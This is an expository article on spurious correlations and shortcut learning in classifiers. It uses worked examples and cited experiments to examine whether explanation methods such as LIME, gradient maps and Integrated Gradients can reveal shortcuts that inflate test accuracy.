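# Whether explanations can detect spurious correlations that inflate a model's test accuracy

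## Spurious correlations, test accuracy and explanations

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a link between an input feature and the correct label that holds in the collected data but has no meaningful connection to the task. For instance, hospitals put tags on their X-rays, and if one hospital treats most of the severe cases, its tag will correlate with a severe diagnosis. A model can then learn to predict severity from the tag. It will do well in testing if the test X-rays come from the same hospitals, but it may fail on X-rays from anywhere else. Explanation methods compute an account of what a model's output depends on, and researchers have proposed using them to detect such a model before anyone relies on it.

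### What a test score measures

Most of the research concerns classifiers, models that assign an input, such as a photograph or a message, one label from a fixed list. Developers collect examples with their correct labels, and a training algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model until its answers match the labels as closely as possible. A large model can do this by memorising the examples, so a good match on them is weak evidence that it will label new ones correctly. Developers therefore set aside part of the data before training, usually at random. Test accuracy is the fraction of these held-out examples that the trained model labels correctly.

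That fraction describes only the examples in the test set, but developers also want to know how the model will do on new ones. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) distinguish the average error on the test set, which anyone can compute, from the expected error, which is the average over infinitely many new examples from the same population. The test error is a good estimate of the expected error if the test examples played no part in building the model, are independent draws from a single distribution, and are numerous enough. Under those conditions, the score supports claims about that population, including which of two models does better on it. Claims about another population, or about a skill such as recognising pneumonia, need further assumptions that the score cannot justify.

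Collecting more test data from the same source does not help detect a spurious correlation in that source. With 1,000 held-out examples, a measured accuracy of 92% has a standard error of a little under one percentage point; with 100,000, it is below a tenth of a point. But if the source contains a spurious correlation, the larger test set contains it too, and only gives a more precise estimate of accuracy on data where the correlation holds.

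*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a toy experiment in which a small neural network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but dropped to random guessing when the researchers removed the link between position and label. It had learned where the objects were and nothing useful about their shape. At least three rules fit the training data (go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels, since the moons were smaller). All three also fit any test set with the same layout, so accuracy on such a test set can't distinguish between them.

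An ordinary test set comes from the same source as the training data and has the same biases, so it is poorly suited to detecting a model's reliance on a spurious correlation. A shifted test set, in which the correlation is absent, balanced or reversed, can expose this reliance, but whoever builds it must already have some idea of what to shift.

Spurious correlations can also inflate test accuracy in data that nobody designed to contain them. In a blog post on the explanation method LIME, Ribeiro (2016) described a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into two classes, atheism and Christianity. The classifier, a random forest of 500 decision trees that vote on the class, reached a test accuracy of 92.4%. The word "Posting", part of the message header, appeared in 21.6% of the training messages and almost 20% of the test messages, but only twice in the Christianity class in each set.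 Because this correlation held in both sets, the task was easier than it would be with messages from elsewhere. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, treat this as common. The data developers use to choose among candidate models often contain the same correlations, so a flawed model can pass both the selection and the final test.

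### Spurious correlations and shortcuts

Data are biased if they contain a spurious correlation, and clean if they serve the same task without it. A shortcut is a spuriously correlated feature that a trained model relies on. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) also treats the correlation as a property of the data and the shortcut as a property of the model. A model trained only on biased data may still rely on the right features. Finding a suspicious tag in a dataset therefore doesn't show that the model relies on it, which is one reason to examine what the model does with the tag.

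A shortcut is also called a Clever Hans strategy, after a horse in Germany in the early 1900s that seemed to do sums and tap out the answers with its foot. In *Clever Hans* (English translation 1911), the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse was reacting to tiny involuntary head movements by the questioner. In tests with large blinders, 89% of the horse's answers were right when it could see the questioner and 6% when it could not.

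Models learn shortcuts partly because nothing in their training prevents it. Steinmann and colleagues give the example of classifying photographs of landbirds and waterbirds. The training algorithm receives images and labels but no definition of a waterbird. Waterbirds mostly appear in front of water, so a rule based on the background fits the labels well, but it misclassifies a landbird at the edge of a lake.

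The same example shows why the data alone don't determine which features are spurious. The background is spurious if the task is to classify birds by their bodily characteristics, but if the task is to classify them by habitat, the background matters and the plumage is spurious, even though the data are the same. A correlation can be spurious whether or not it is an accident of how someone collected the data. A photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures is such an accident, but waterbirds really do spend more time on water, so a perfectly representative sample would still contain the correlation between waterbirds and water backgrounds.

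In statistics, a correlation is spurious if two variables appear related only by coincidence or because some outside variable affects both. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Ye et al., 2024) starts from this definition, but it does not fit machine learning very well. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of the tides and the brightness of the night. Neither causes the other, since both follow the moon, so the correlation is spurious by this definition, yet brightness might predict the tides reasonably well. Of the 65 machine-learning papers Bell and Wang read on the subject, very few relied on a formal causal definition. Researchers objected to a correlation because it was irrelevant to the task, because it would not hold in new data, because a human would not use it, or because using it would do harm.

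These objections often apply together. In a well-known pneumonia study, a model picked up the metal token that technicians place in the corner of a chest X-ray, and all four objections apply to it. Sometimes only some of them do. A faint texture that no radiologist has ever noticed, but that accompanies the disease in every hospital, would generalise even though it isn't human-like, and whether to call it spurious is then a medical question. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation*, make the same point about a hospital tag on X-rays of children's hands. The tag has no clinical bearing on the child's age, so it is spurious if it predicts age, but judging this takes domain expertise. This limits what any explanation can do by itself. It can indicate that the output depends on the top left corner, but the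 reader has to know that it shouldn't.

### Four kinds of explanation

The explanations at issue are mostly post hoc, meaning that someone applies them to a finished model. Four kinds recur in the research.

- A **feature attribution** gives each part of an input a score for its contribution to the output. For images it usually takes the form of a heat map over the picture; for texts, a list of words with weights.
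- A **concept-based explanation** measures how far an output depends on an idea that the user names and illustrates with examples, such as "stripes" or "hospital tag".
- A **training-example ranking** lists the training examples that had the most influence on a given prediction.
- A **counterfactual explanation** is a minimally changed version of the input that would alter the model's decision. If erasing a tag from an X-ray is enough to turn "arthritis" into "healthy", the pair of images shows it.

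Ribeiro's newsgroup classifier correctly labelled one message as atheism, and LIME explained the prediction with a list of six weighted words. Two of them, "Host" and "NNTP", came from the message's header and have no bearing on atheism, but they accounted for 0.14 and 0.12 of the label's probability. Without them, that probability would fall from 0.57 to about 0.31.

### Three meanings of detection

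The claim that an explanation detects a shortcut can mean that the explanation contains a trace of the shortcut. More strictly, it can mean that the trace is absent when the model does not use the feature. It can also mean that a person who reads the explanation without being told what to look for reaches the right conclusion about the model. People easily confuse these claims, but each requires a different kind of evidence.

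Testing whether an explanation reveals a shortcut requires a model that certainly uses one. Adebayo and colleagues add a spurious feature, such as a tag, to the training data and confirm that the model depends on it. They can then compare the model's heat map with an ideal one that marks only that feature. This comparison tests what the explanation contains without involving human readers, so a good result doesn't show whether anyone would notice the shortcut.

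It also leaves open whether the explanation depends on the model. Suppose a method marks every object with sharp edges. It will mark the tag on every X-ray and pass the check for a trace, but it won't help an engineer tell which of two models relies on tags. Pointing to a spurious feature that the model does not use is a false alarm. To measure false alarms, researchers run the same explanation method on the model and on a control model for the same task that they have verified does not use the shortcut. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, found that five popular attribution methods highlighted a watermark on test images almost regardless of whether the watermark had carried any information about the label in training.

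A person's verdict on a model depends on more than the explanation. A reader may overlook the bright patch in the corner, mistake it for anatomy, or notice it and think it harmless. People may also reject sound models. Someone who distrusts all models will reject every biased one without having detected the bias, so a study has to show participants sound models too. Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment. They told one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals and did not tell the other. For comparison, some participants saw the model's predictions without an explanation. A design like this can show whether an explanation changes decisions, which even a precise comparison of heat maps with an ideal cannot show.

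### Known and unknown shortcuts

A shortcut is known if the person checking the model already suspects the feature, and unknown otherwise. The same tag can therefore be a known shortcut to a radiologist who has read about such cases and an unknown one to an engineer who hasn't.

Adebayo and colleagues imagine an engineer whose colleague gives her a neural network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays but relies on a hospital tag. If she suspects the tag, she can check for it with each kind of explanation they tested. She can compute the attribution for the diagnosis associated with the tag, using X-rays that carry it, and see whether the tag is highlighted. She can supply "hospital tag" as a concept and read its score. With a training-example ranking, she can start from a test X-ray that has the tag and see whether the most influential training images have it too. Each of these checks requires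 her to suspect the tag already.

These procedures work less well when a practitioner does not already suspect that the model relies on a hospital tag. She does not know which X-rays to open, and a heat map cannot mark the tag on an X-ray that does not have one. If she tests for concepts, she will think of clinical ones rather than the tag. Even if she happens to open a tagged X-ray, she has to notice the tag among the other areas the map has marked and recognise that the model should not be using it. Counterfactual explanations, which Adebayo and colleagues did not test, make this easier because the method proposes a change to the image, so she does not have to name the feature in advance. However, the method can only propose changes that its image generator can make, and she still has to recognise that the change should not have mattered.

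Engineers can also confirm a known shortcut without using explanations. An engineer who suspects that a model relies on the tag can paste it onto X-rays that lack it and count how many diagnoses change. Adebayo and colleagues use essentially this test to establish which of their models are biased before they evaluate any explanations. Engineers can't directly test for a feature that nobody suspects, so an explanation that could detect one would be much more useful.

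Ribeiro's post takes the hopeful view. He thought the header words were hard to spot from the accuracy or the raw data but easy to spot with an explanation. For that classifier he was probably right, because "NNTP" is a readable string, and anyone who knows what a message header looks like will see that it is irrelevant to an argument about religion. A smudge of colour on a knee X-ray is much harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues examined the conflict between demonstrations like Ribeiro's and studies in which practitioners struggled to find spurious signals with explanations. In 2022 they concluded that, for image classifiers, three of the four kinds of explanation could identify reliance on a visible spurious signal, provided the practitioner already knew of the signal.

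## How biased data raise test accuracy

A small worked example shows how much a spurious correlation can raise test accuracy, and what happens to that gain when the correlation changes.

### A worked example

Suppose a model has to tell pictures of dogs from pictures of cats, with equal numbers of each. A single number x, the content score, summarizes everything in a picture that bears on which animal it shows. x is normally distributed with variance 1, and its mean is +1 for dogs and −1 for cats. The best rule that uses only x is to answer "dog" when x is above zero. This rule labels a dog correctly with probability Φ(1), or 84.1%, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. By symmetry, it labels cats correctly at the same rate.

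Now suppose that 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures carry a watermark, regardless of x. A marked picture is then four times as likely to show a dog as a cat. By Bayes' rule, the log odds of "dog" are 2x from the content, plus ln 4 (about 1.386) if the watermark is present or minus ln 4 if it is absent. The best rule is to answer "dog" when the total is positive, which means when x is above −0.693 for marked pictures and above +0.693 for unmarked ones. The model's prediction still depends on the animal, but it takes less evidence of a dog to get the answer "dog" when the watermark is present, and more when it is absent.

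This rule is right about a marked dog with probability Φ(1.693), or 95.5%, and about an unmarked dog with probability Φ(0.307), or 62.1%. For cats the two figures swap places. Overall accuracy on data with the same bias is

0.8 · Φ(1.693) + 0.2 · Φ(0.307) ≈ 88.8%.

The watermark adds 4.7 percentage points to the model's accuracy. By itself it would give only 80% accuracy, less than the content does, so a clue can raise a model's accuracy even when it is less predictive than the real evidence.

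The same rule is 78.8% accurate on a shifted test set in which half of each class carries the watermark. Its accuracy is 68.7% if the correlation is reversed, with the watermark on 20% of dogs and 80% of cats. The rule that ignores the watermark is 84.1% accurate on all three test sets, which is lower than the first rule's accuracy on the ordinary test set but higher on the other two.

A stronger correlation inflates test accuracy more. When the watermark appears on 60% of dogs and 40% of cats, the best rule is only half a point more accurate than one that uses content alone. When it appears on 95% of dogs and 5% of cats, the best rule reaches 96.0% accuracy on data with the same correlation but only 65.6% on balanced data. A real network only approximates the best rule, but training pushes it toward that rule because using the watermark reduces its errors on the training examples.

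### The newsgroups classifiers

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME, found the same reversal in real text. They used the newsgroup messages on atheism and Christianity, this time with a support vector machine, a classifier that learns a boundary between two classes. They trained one on the original messages and another on a cleaned version, from which they had removed by hand many of the words that would not generalise. They wanted to know whether people could tell from explanations which classifier would do better in the real world, so they downloaded 819 web pages on each subject to measure real-world accuracy.

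| Trained on | Accuracy on newsgroup test set | Accuracy on religion web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original messages | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned messages | 88.6% | 69.0% |

A developer with only the newsgroup test set would choose the original classifier, which is 5.4 points more accurate there. But that classifier is 11.7 points less accurate on the web pages, where it does little better than chance.

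The header word "Posting" is one reason for the high test accuracy. It appears in about a fifth of the messages, almost all of them in the atheism class. If the classes were the same size, a rule that answered "atheism" whenever the word appeared and "Christianity" otherwise would be right about 72% of the time without using any words about religion. "Posting" and "Host" both come from the header line NNTP-Posting-Host, which identifies the computer that sent the message. The classifier also relied on "Re", which marks a reply. Web pages have no such headers. Removing the headers did not solve the problem, because the classifier then relied on the names of people who posted often.

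The shortcuts explain only part of the drop. The cleaned classifier also lost almost 20 points on the web pages, which differ from newsgroup messages in style and vocabulary as well as in their headers, and some unhelpful words remained after the cleaning. Comparing the two classifiers on the same web pages gives better evidence of the shortcuts' effect, because the change of material was the same for both.

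A second test uses only newsgroup messages. *The 20 newsgroups text dataset*, the guide to these data in the machine-learning library scikit-learn, describes a simple word-counting classifier trained on four of the groups. It reports an F-score, which combines the share of each class that the classifier finds with the share of its answers that are right. A perfect classifier scores 1. This one scored 0.88 on ordinary test messages and 0.77 once headers, signatures and quoted replies were removed. Retraining it on messages without this material left the score at 0.77. The extra material had therefore raised the score in this case without making the classifier noticeably worse at classifying the remaining text. Some of the drop may come from lost content, since quoted replies often discuss the topic. The guide still recommends removing this material and accepting the lower score as more realistic.

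### The same photographs with different watermarks

Web pages differ from newsgroup messages in many ways, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of one correlation. Clark and colleagues, who mainly studied heat maps, kept the photographs the same and varied only the watermark. They made three datasets from 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs. One had no watermarks, a biased one had a translucent logo on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures, and a balanced one had the logo on half of each. They trained the same type of neural network on each dataset and tested every model on all three test sets, averaging the results over five random splits of the data and five random starting points for training.

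They measured performance by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For this task, AUROC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen dog a higher "dog" score than a randomly chosen cat. Random guessing scores 50 on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Model trained on | Biased test set | Balanced test set | Test set without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased data | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
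| Balanced data | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| Data without watermarks | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

If two teams each tested on their own data, the team with the biased data would report 92.3 and the team with no watermarks in its data would report 89.8. The first team would score higher despite having worse data. However, these scores do not compare the models on equal terms, because the two test sets contain the same photographs with different watermarks.

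Each column compares the models on a single test set. On the biased test set, the model trained on biased data is 7.6 points ahead of the model trained without watermarks. Part of that lead probably arises because the second model had never seen a watermark, so a logo across the picture makes the image harder for it to classify. The model trained on balanced data is a fairer comparison because it had seen many watermarks but could learn nothing about the label from them. It scored 88.7, so the correlation itself added about 3.6 points.

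Each row shows how one kind of model's accuracy on the same photographs changes with the watermarks. Accuracy falls by more than 13 points for the model trained on biased data when the watermark becomes uninformative, but hardly changes for the model trained on balanced data.

The biased model has a higher AUROC with no watermarks (86.3) than with balanced ones (79.0), and the worked example shows why. If no picture has a watermark, the rule requires the same extra evidence of a dog from every picture. Its accuracy falls to 78.8%, as it does on balanced data, but the pictures stay in the order that content alone would give, and AUROC depends only on the order. In the example, AUROC would be 95.6 on biased data, 87.6 on balanced data and 92.1 without watermarks, and the 92.1 is the same as for content alone. The network shows the same pattern, but its 86.3 is below the 89.8 of the model trained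 without watermarks, which suggests that it had also learned less about cats and dogs.

Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with pictures of animals and vehicles, using overall lightness as the spurious feature. They darkened half of the animal pictures and lightened half of the vehicle pictures, so a darkened picture always showed an animal and a lightened one always showed a vehicle. The model trained on these data had an AUROC of 96.8 on its own test set and 64.3 on a balanced one. A model trained on pictures with unaltered lightness scored 89.8 on its own test set.

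### Why more data from the same source do not help

A larger ordinary test set only measures the 88.8% in the worked example more precisely, and cross-validation has the same limitation. In cross-validation, the developer divides the data into, say, five parts, trains on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has served as the test set. This makes good use of scarce data and shows how much the score varies between splits. But the watermark is on about 80% of the dogs in each part, so all five scores are too high in the same way. The blog post on *LIME* warned against trusting high cross-validation accuracy for this reason.

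More careful splits don't necessarily break the correlation either. The newsgroups data are split by date, with later messages in the test set, but the headers were still informative in those messages. In medicine, researchers often keep patients in the training data out of the test data, so that the model can't succeed by recognising people it has already seen. A correlation between a hospital's tag and a diagnosis remains after this split because it holds across patients.

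Biased data can also make it harder to choose between models. In a simulation, Ribeiro and colleagues added ten artificial features to a set of product reviews. In the training data and the validation data (the held-out examples that developers use to compare candidate models), each feature was twice as common in one class as in the other. In the final test data, it was equally common in both. The researchers trained random forests repeatedly to get pairs whose validation accuracies were within 0.1% of each other but whose test accuracies differed by at least 5%, so a developer could not have used the validation data to pick the better model.

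### Checks that need no explanation method

Developers can look for shortcuts by changing the test instead of explaining the model, for example by building a shifted test set. Some versions of *SpurBreast* (2025), a collection of breast MRI scans, have a deliberate correlation between the tumour label and another attribute, such as the patient's ethnicity, in the training and validation data but not in the test data. A model that exploits the correlation will do well in validation and worse on the test data. Such a set covers only the attribute that its builders suspected, so it can miss other shortcuts. For the pictures of stars and moons, Geirhos and colleagues point out that randomising the size of the objects would defeat a rule that counts white pixels. That change would not affect a rule based on position.

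Developers can test a model on data from a different source, like the religion web pages, without having to name the feature. But they need a second set of labelled examples, which may contain the same correlation. X-rays from another hospital won't reveal reliance on a tag if that hospital also tags its severe cases. A drop in accuracy is also hard to interpret, because the two sources may differ in many other ways.

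A developer can also break down accuracy by subgroup within the existing test set. In the worked example, accuracy would be 95.5% for marked dogs and unmarked cats, and 62.1% for unmarked dogs and marked cats. The overall accuracy is still 88.8% because the first two groups make up 80% of the pictures. The average of the two subgroup figures predicts the accuracy on balanced data. This method needs no new pictures, but someone has to suspect the watermark and record which pictures have one. A gap between subgroups can also arise without a spurious correlation, if one group is harder to classify.

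Delzer and Bender found that needing such labels was a serious obstacle in practice, because annotating every example by hand is often infeasible. The groups that matter may also be tiny. If the watermark matches the class in 99% of pictures, a test set of 1,000 contains only about five unmarked dogs and five marked cats, far too few to measure accuracy on. Delzer and Bender found that this shortage made validation data unreliable for choosing models and training settings.

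It may be possible to find the examples that go against a spurious correlation without labelling anything. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, used Waterbirds, a benchmark of landbirds and waterbirds whose backgrounds usually match the bird. A model trained in the ordinary way had only 57.3% accuracy on its worst subgroup. Kumar altered every training picture in a fixed way and noted which predictions flipped. Predictions flipped far more often for pictures that went against the correlation, apparently because the model had fitted them one by one instead of by a general rule. Giving these pictures more weight in training raised accuracy on the worst subgroup to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the true subgroups were known. The procedure does not identify the feature behind the problem, so a person would still have to work out what the pictures have in common.

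### Testing with the real content removed

Another check is to remove the part of the input that should matter and test whether a classifier can still predict the label. With the animals in the worked example blanked out, a classifier should be no more than 50% accurate, but it could reach 80% if the watermark were left in.

Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise?*, applied this check to datasets of recorded speech used to train models that detect illness from the voice. Liu and colleagues had detected Alzheimer's disease with nearly 100% accuracy from the silent parts of the recordings in one such dataset, so Jouaiti and Ma examined five others. They used software to find the stretches without speech, joined these together, and trained classifiers on them. They then compared these classifiers with ones trained on the full recordings, testing each on speakers who were not in its training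 data.

The table gives their F-scores, averaged across classes and weighted by class size, for wav2vec 2.0, a speech model that was one of their three ways of turning sound into numbers.

| Dataset | What the classifier predicts | Full recording | Non-speech only |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | Dysarthria (impaired control of speech) | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| DAIC-WOZ | Depression | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Neurovoz | Parkinson's disease | 0.75 | 0.65 |
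| MDVR-KCL | Parkinson's disease | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| UCLASS | Where the recording was made | 0.85 | 0.89 |

TORGO looks the most suspicious. With all three sets of sound features, the classifier scored higher on the non-speech parts than on the full recordings. Microphones, rooms or background noise may have differed between patients and healthy speakers. Jouaiti and Ma's feature attribution for this dataset found that the most important features were related to loudness, which depends on how far away the microphone is. When they equalised the loudness of the recordings, the classifier still scored 0.92 on the non-speech parts, so loudness cannot have been the only clue.

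The other results are less clear. For DAIC-WOZ, equal scores with and without speech may mean only that neither classifier works well. About three quarters of the participants were not depressed, so a classifier that labelled everyone "not depressed" would score around 0.66. Some of Jouaiti and Ma's scores with other sound features were no higher than that, on full recordings as well as on silence. MDVR-KCL mostly passes the check, since its score fell sharply without speech for all three sets of features. UCLASS contains only people who stutter, so its result does not concern diagnosis. It shows that the sound of a recording reveals where it was made, which a classifier could use as a shortcut if one site had more patients than another.

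TORGO has 15 speakers, so a test group of one fifth has only three people, and a difference between 0.87 and 0.90 means little. The "silence" may also have contained some speech. The software counted a stretch as speech only when its confidence score was fairly high, so it could have missed the faint or slurred speech expected from some of these patients.

Even a clear result would show only that the data contain a spurious correlation. A classifier trained on silence has to use whatever the silence contains, but one trained on full recordings might rely on the voice. A developer can check by removing the relevant content from the trained model's inputs. Jouaiti and Ma cite work by Haynes and colleagues in which hiding the lungs in chest X-rays made no difference to the performance of some models that diagnose COVID-19, so those models must have been using something else.

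Removing the content requires less foresight than the other checks. The developer needs to know where the legitimate evidence is, but doesn't have to guess what the shortcut might be. Jouaiti and Ma didn't need a theory about microphones, and they recommend the test as a routine step. However, it only finds shortcuts outside the content. If the scanner at one hospital makes lungs look slightly darker, removing the lungs also removes that clue, so a model that relies on it will still pass.

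### When the correlation persists

A correlation can be worth exploiting if it continues to hold in use. If 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats that the model classifies in use continue to have the watermark, its real accuracy is 88.8%, and ignoring the watermark would cause more errors. Even if the correlation weakens, the rule that uses the watermark in the worked example is more accurate than one that uses content alone, as long as the watermark points to the right class in more than about 66% of pictures.

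Clark and colleagues accept part of this argument. They consider a genetic disposition that causes both the symptoms of a disease and changes in medical images. The image changes do not cause the symptoms, but both result from stable biology, so a model that predicts the diagnosis from the image might well work in new groups of patients. A watermark is much less dependable. The photographer could start taking as many pictures of cats as of dogs, redesign the logo, or contribute nothing to the next batch of pictures. An ordinary test score is the same whether the correlation is stable or unstable, so deciding whether to rely on a correlation requires knowing what produces it.

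Using a stable correlation can also raise average accuracy while lowering it for some groups. The rule that ignores the watermark classifies 84.1% of unmarked dogs correctly, compared with 62.1% for the rule that uses it. Similarly, a model that uses the hospital to predict how ill patients are could gain overall accuracy while misclassifying more of the severely ill patients at a hospital that usually treats mild cases.

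The correlation may also be real across the whole dataset but useless where the model is used. A hospital's tag helps predict severity when X-rays from several hospitals are mixed, but a doctor at one hospital sees the same tag on every X-ray. Likewise, if every picture in the worked example had the watermark, the model would label 95.5% of the dogs correctly but only 62.1% of the cats, for an overall accuracy of 78.8%.

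## What each kind of explanation shows when a model uses a shortcut

The classifier from the worked example in the last section is a convenient test case for explanation methods, because its reliance on the watermark is known exactly. One formula gives its log odds of "dog":

score = 2x + 2.77m − 1.39

Here x is again the content score, m is 1 if the picture has a watermark and 0 if it does not, and a positive score means "dog". A typical dog has x = 1, so it scores 3.38 with a watermark and 0.61 without one, which correspond to probabilities of 97% and 65%. A useful explanation would show that the watermark adds 2.77 to the score. Real image classifiers receive thousands of pixel values instead of two numbers, so their shortcuts are usually harder to see.

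### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) needs only the model's outputs, so it works on any classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues first divide the input into parts that a person can recognise. In a text, the parts are words. In an image, they are superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. LIME then makes thousands of altered copies of the input, each with a random selection of parts deleted or greyed out, and runs the model on all of them. Finally, it fits a linear model g that predicts the classifier's output from the parts that are present. The fit minimises

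Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

where z is an altered copy, z′ records which parts it kept, and f(z) is the classifier's output for it. The weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) shrinks as the copy's distance D from the original grows, so the copies most like the original matter most. To keep the explanation short, LIME first selects K parts with Lasso, a form of regression that drops less useful variables, and then fits weights for those parts alone.

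Suppose a typical marked dog has two parts, the animal and the watermark, and that greying out the animal sets x to 0. The model's probability of "dog" is 97% with both parts, 80% with only the watermark, 65% with only the animal, and 20% with neither. If all four copies count equally, the fitted weights are 0.31 for the animal and 0.46 for the watermark. A reader can see from these weights that the model relies more on the watermark than on the animal, which is a sign that something is wrong.

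LIME only removes parts that are present in an image, so when it explains an image of a dog without the watermark, the watermark can't appear in the explanation, even though the missing watermark has lowered the probability from 97% to 65%. To detect the shortcut, the user therefore has to supply an image that contains it.

LIME also can't reveal a shortcut unless removing parts of the input removes the shortcut. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The sepia tone covers the whole photograph, so a list of important patches can't explain the prediction.

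LIME's output also depends on its random copies and its settings. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, made artificial data with eight features. Some features determined which region a point belonged to, and different features determined the label within each region. They ran LIME 100 times on a point from each region. In several regions, LIME mostly selected the features that separated the regions and missed the ones that determined the label there. When they drew the copies for one of these points from a range ten times narrower, LIME selected the local features. A user with the default settings could miss a shortcut that the model uses only for certain inputs.

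### Choosing which predictions to explain

A shortcut may show up in some explanations and not in others, so a user's judgment of the model can depend on which inputs she checks. Zhang and colleagues also trained a classifier to separate newsgroup messages about electronics from those about cryptography, with a test accuracy of 92%. For one message, LIME consistently picked "crypto", "Sternlight" and "netcom", which the researchers considered relevant. For another, it picked words unrelated to either subject. Even in the first message, "Sternlight" and "netcom" could be shortcuts, since Sternlight is a surname and Netcom was an internet provider. They may be like the names of frequent posters in the religion newsgroups.

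Random selection often misses a shortcut. Since "Posting" appeared in only about a fifth of the religion messages, six messages chosen at random would all lack it about a quarter of the time. If a shortcut appears in only 1% of inputs, a user needs about 300 random explanations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Ribeiro and colleagues proposed a procedure called submodular pick for choosing a small, varied set of explanations.

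1. Run LIME on every candidate input and put the weights in a table W, with a row for each input and a column for each word.
2. Give each word j an importance I_j = √(Σ|W_ij|), summing over the inputs i. Words that matter in many explanations score highly.
3. Choose the input whose explanation covers the greatest total importance.
4. Keep adding the input that contributes the most importance not yet covered, until the set reaches the number of explanations that the user is willing to read.

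This greedy procedure always covers at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the importance covered by the best possible set of the same size. A header word that affects a fifth of the predictions would have high importance, so the procedure would soon pick a message that contains it, then pick messages that show other features. In a simulation by Ribeiro and colleagues, simulated users identified the better of two classifiers more often with this procedure than with random selection, especially when they saw only a few explanations. A rare shortcut would have low importance, so the procedure might never pick a message that shows it.

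The procedure is harder to apply to images because a patch in one photograph has no obvious counterpart in another, whereas the word "Posting" is the same in every message. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested comparing patches by features such as their colours, but left this for later work. Explaining every candidate prediction can also be slow. In 2016, LIME took about ten minutes to explain one prediction of a large image network, so 1,000 pictures would have taken about a week.

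### Gradients and SmoothGrad

Gradient methods use the model's internal calculations. If S is the model's score for a class, the gradient map is

M(x) = ∂S/∂x

which gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the score changes when that pixel changes slightly. In the worked example, the gradient is 2 for content and 2.77 for the watermark on every picture, whether or not it has a watermark. A raw gradient can therefore reveal this shortcut on an unmarked picture.

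That advantage may not carry over to real images. A watermark is a pattern across many pixels, so a tiny change to one pixel in an empty corner produces nothing like it. The network may respond strongly to a complete watermark but hardly at all to such a change.

Gradients can also be small for a feature that matters a great deal. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. On the flat part the gradient is zero, even though the input raised the output to 1. The same problem occurs in the worked example if the user explains the probability instead of the score. For a typical marked dog, the watermark's gradient is only 0.09, but removing the watermark lowers the probability by 0.32. The gradient for content shrinks by the same factor, so the watermark's gradient is still larger. In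 a deep network, one feature may be on a flat part while another is not, so the ranking may change.

Gradient maps of images tend to look noisy. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that the gradient fluctuates sharply between pictures that look identical to a person. SmoothGrad therefore adds random noise to the picture, computes the gradient map, repeats this n times and averages the results:

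M̂(x) = (1/n) Σ M(x + noise)

In the SmoothGrad paper's experiments, noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range generally worked well, and the maps changed little beyond 50 samples. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the maps as slightly less precise about the exact input but much clearer. In the worked example, the gradient is the same everywhere, so SmoothGrad also gives 2 and 2.77.

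A map can be clearer without being more accurate. Smilkov and colleagues had no ground truth to compare their maps with, so they judged them partly by whether the highlights fell on the object rather than the background. That standard is unsuitable for finding shortcuts, because an accurate map of a model that relies on the background would fail it.

Some methods multiply the gradient by the pixel's value. In a linear model, this product is the feature's contribution to the model's score, so the watermark gets 2.77 if it is present and 0 if it is absent. A pixel with the value zero therefore gets an attribution of zero, however much the model depends on it. Smilkov and colleagues point out that if zero means black, these methods can never highlight a black ball on a white background. They would also miss a black label pasted onto a photograph.

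### Integrated Gradients and SHAP

Other attribution methods explain the difference between the model's output for an input and its output for a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of information. Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x and accumulates the gradients along the way. The attribution for feature i is

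(x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

where F is the model's output and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In practice, a computer approximates the integral by adding up the gradients at 20 to 300 points. Because the method follows the whole path, it registers a feature whose effect has flattened out by the time it reaches the input. The attributions always add up to F(x) − F(x′).

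For images, the usual baseline is a black picture. In the worked example, the corresponding baseline is x = 0 and m = 0, which scores −1.39. A typical marked dog scores 3.38, which is 4.77 above the baseline, with 2 coming from content and 2.77 from the watermark. An unmarked dog gets 2 from content and 0 from the watermark. The penalty for having no watermark is part of the baseline's score, which a heat map does not display, so the model looks sound on the pictures that lack the shortcut.

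An explanation can be easy to read when the input contains the shortcut, particularly in text. Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a model that sorted questions by the kind of answer they needed. The method showed that the model treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question.

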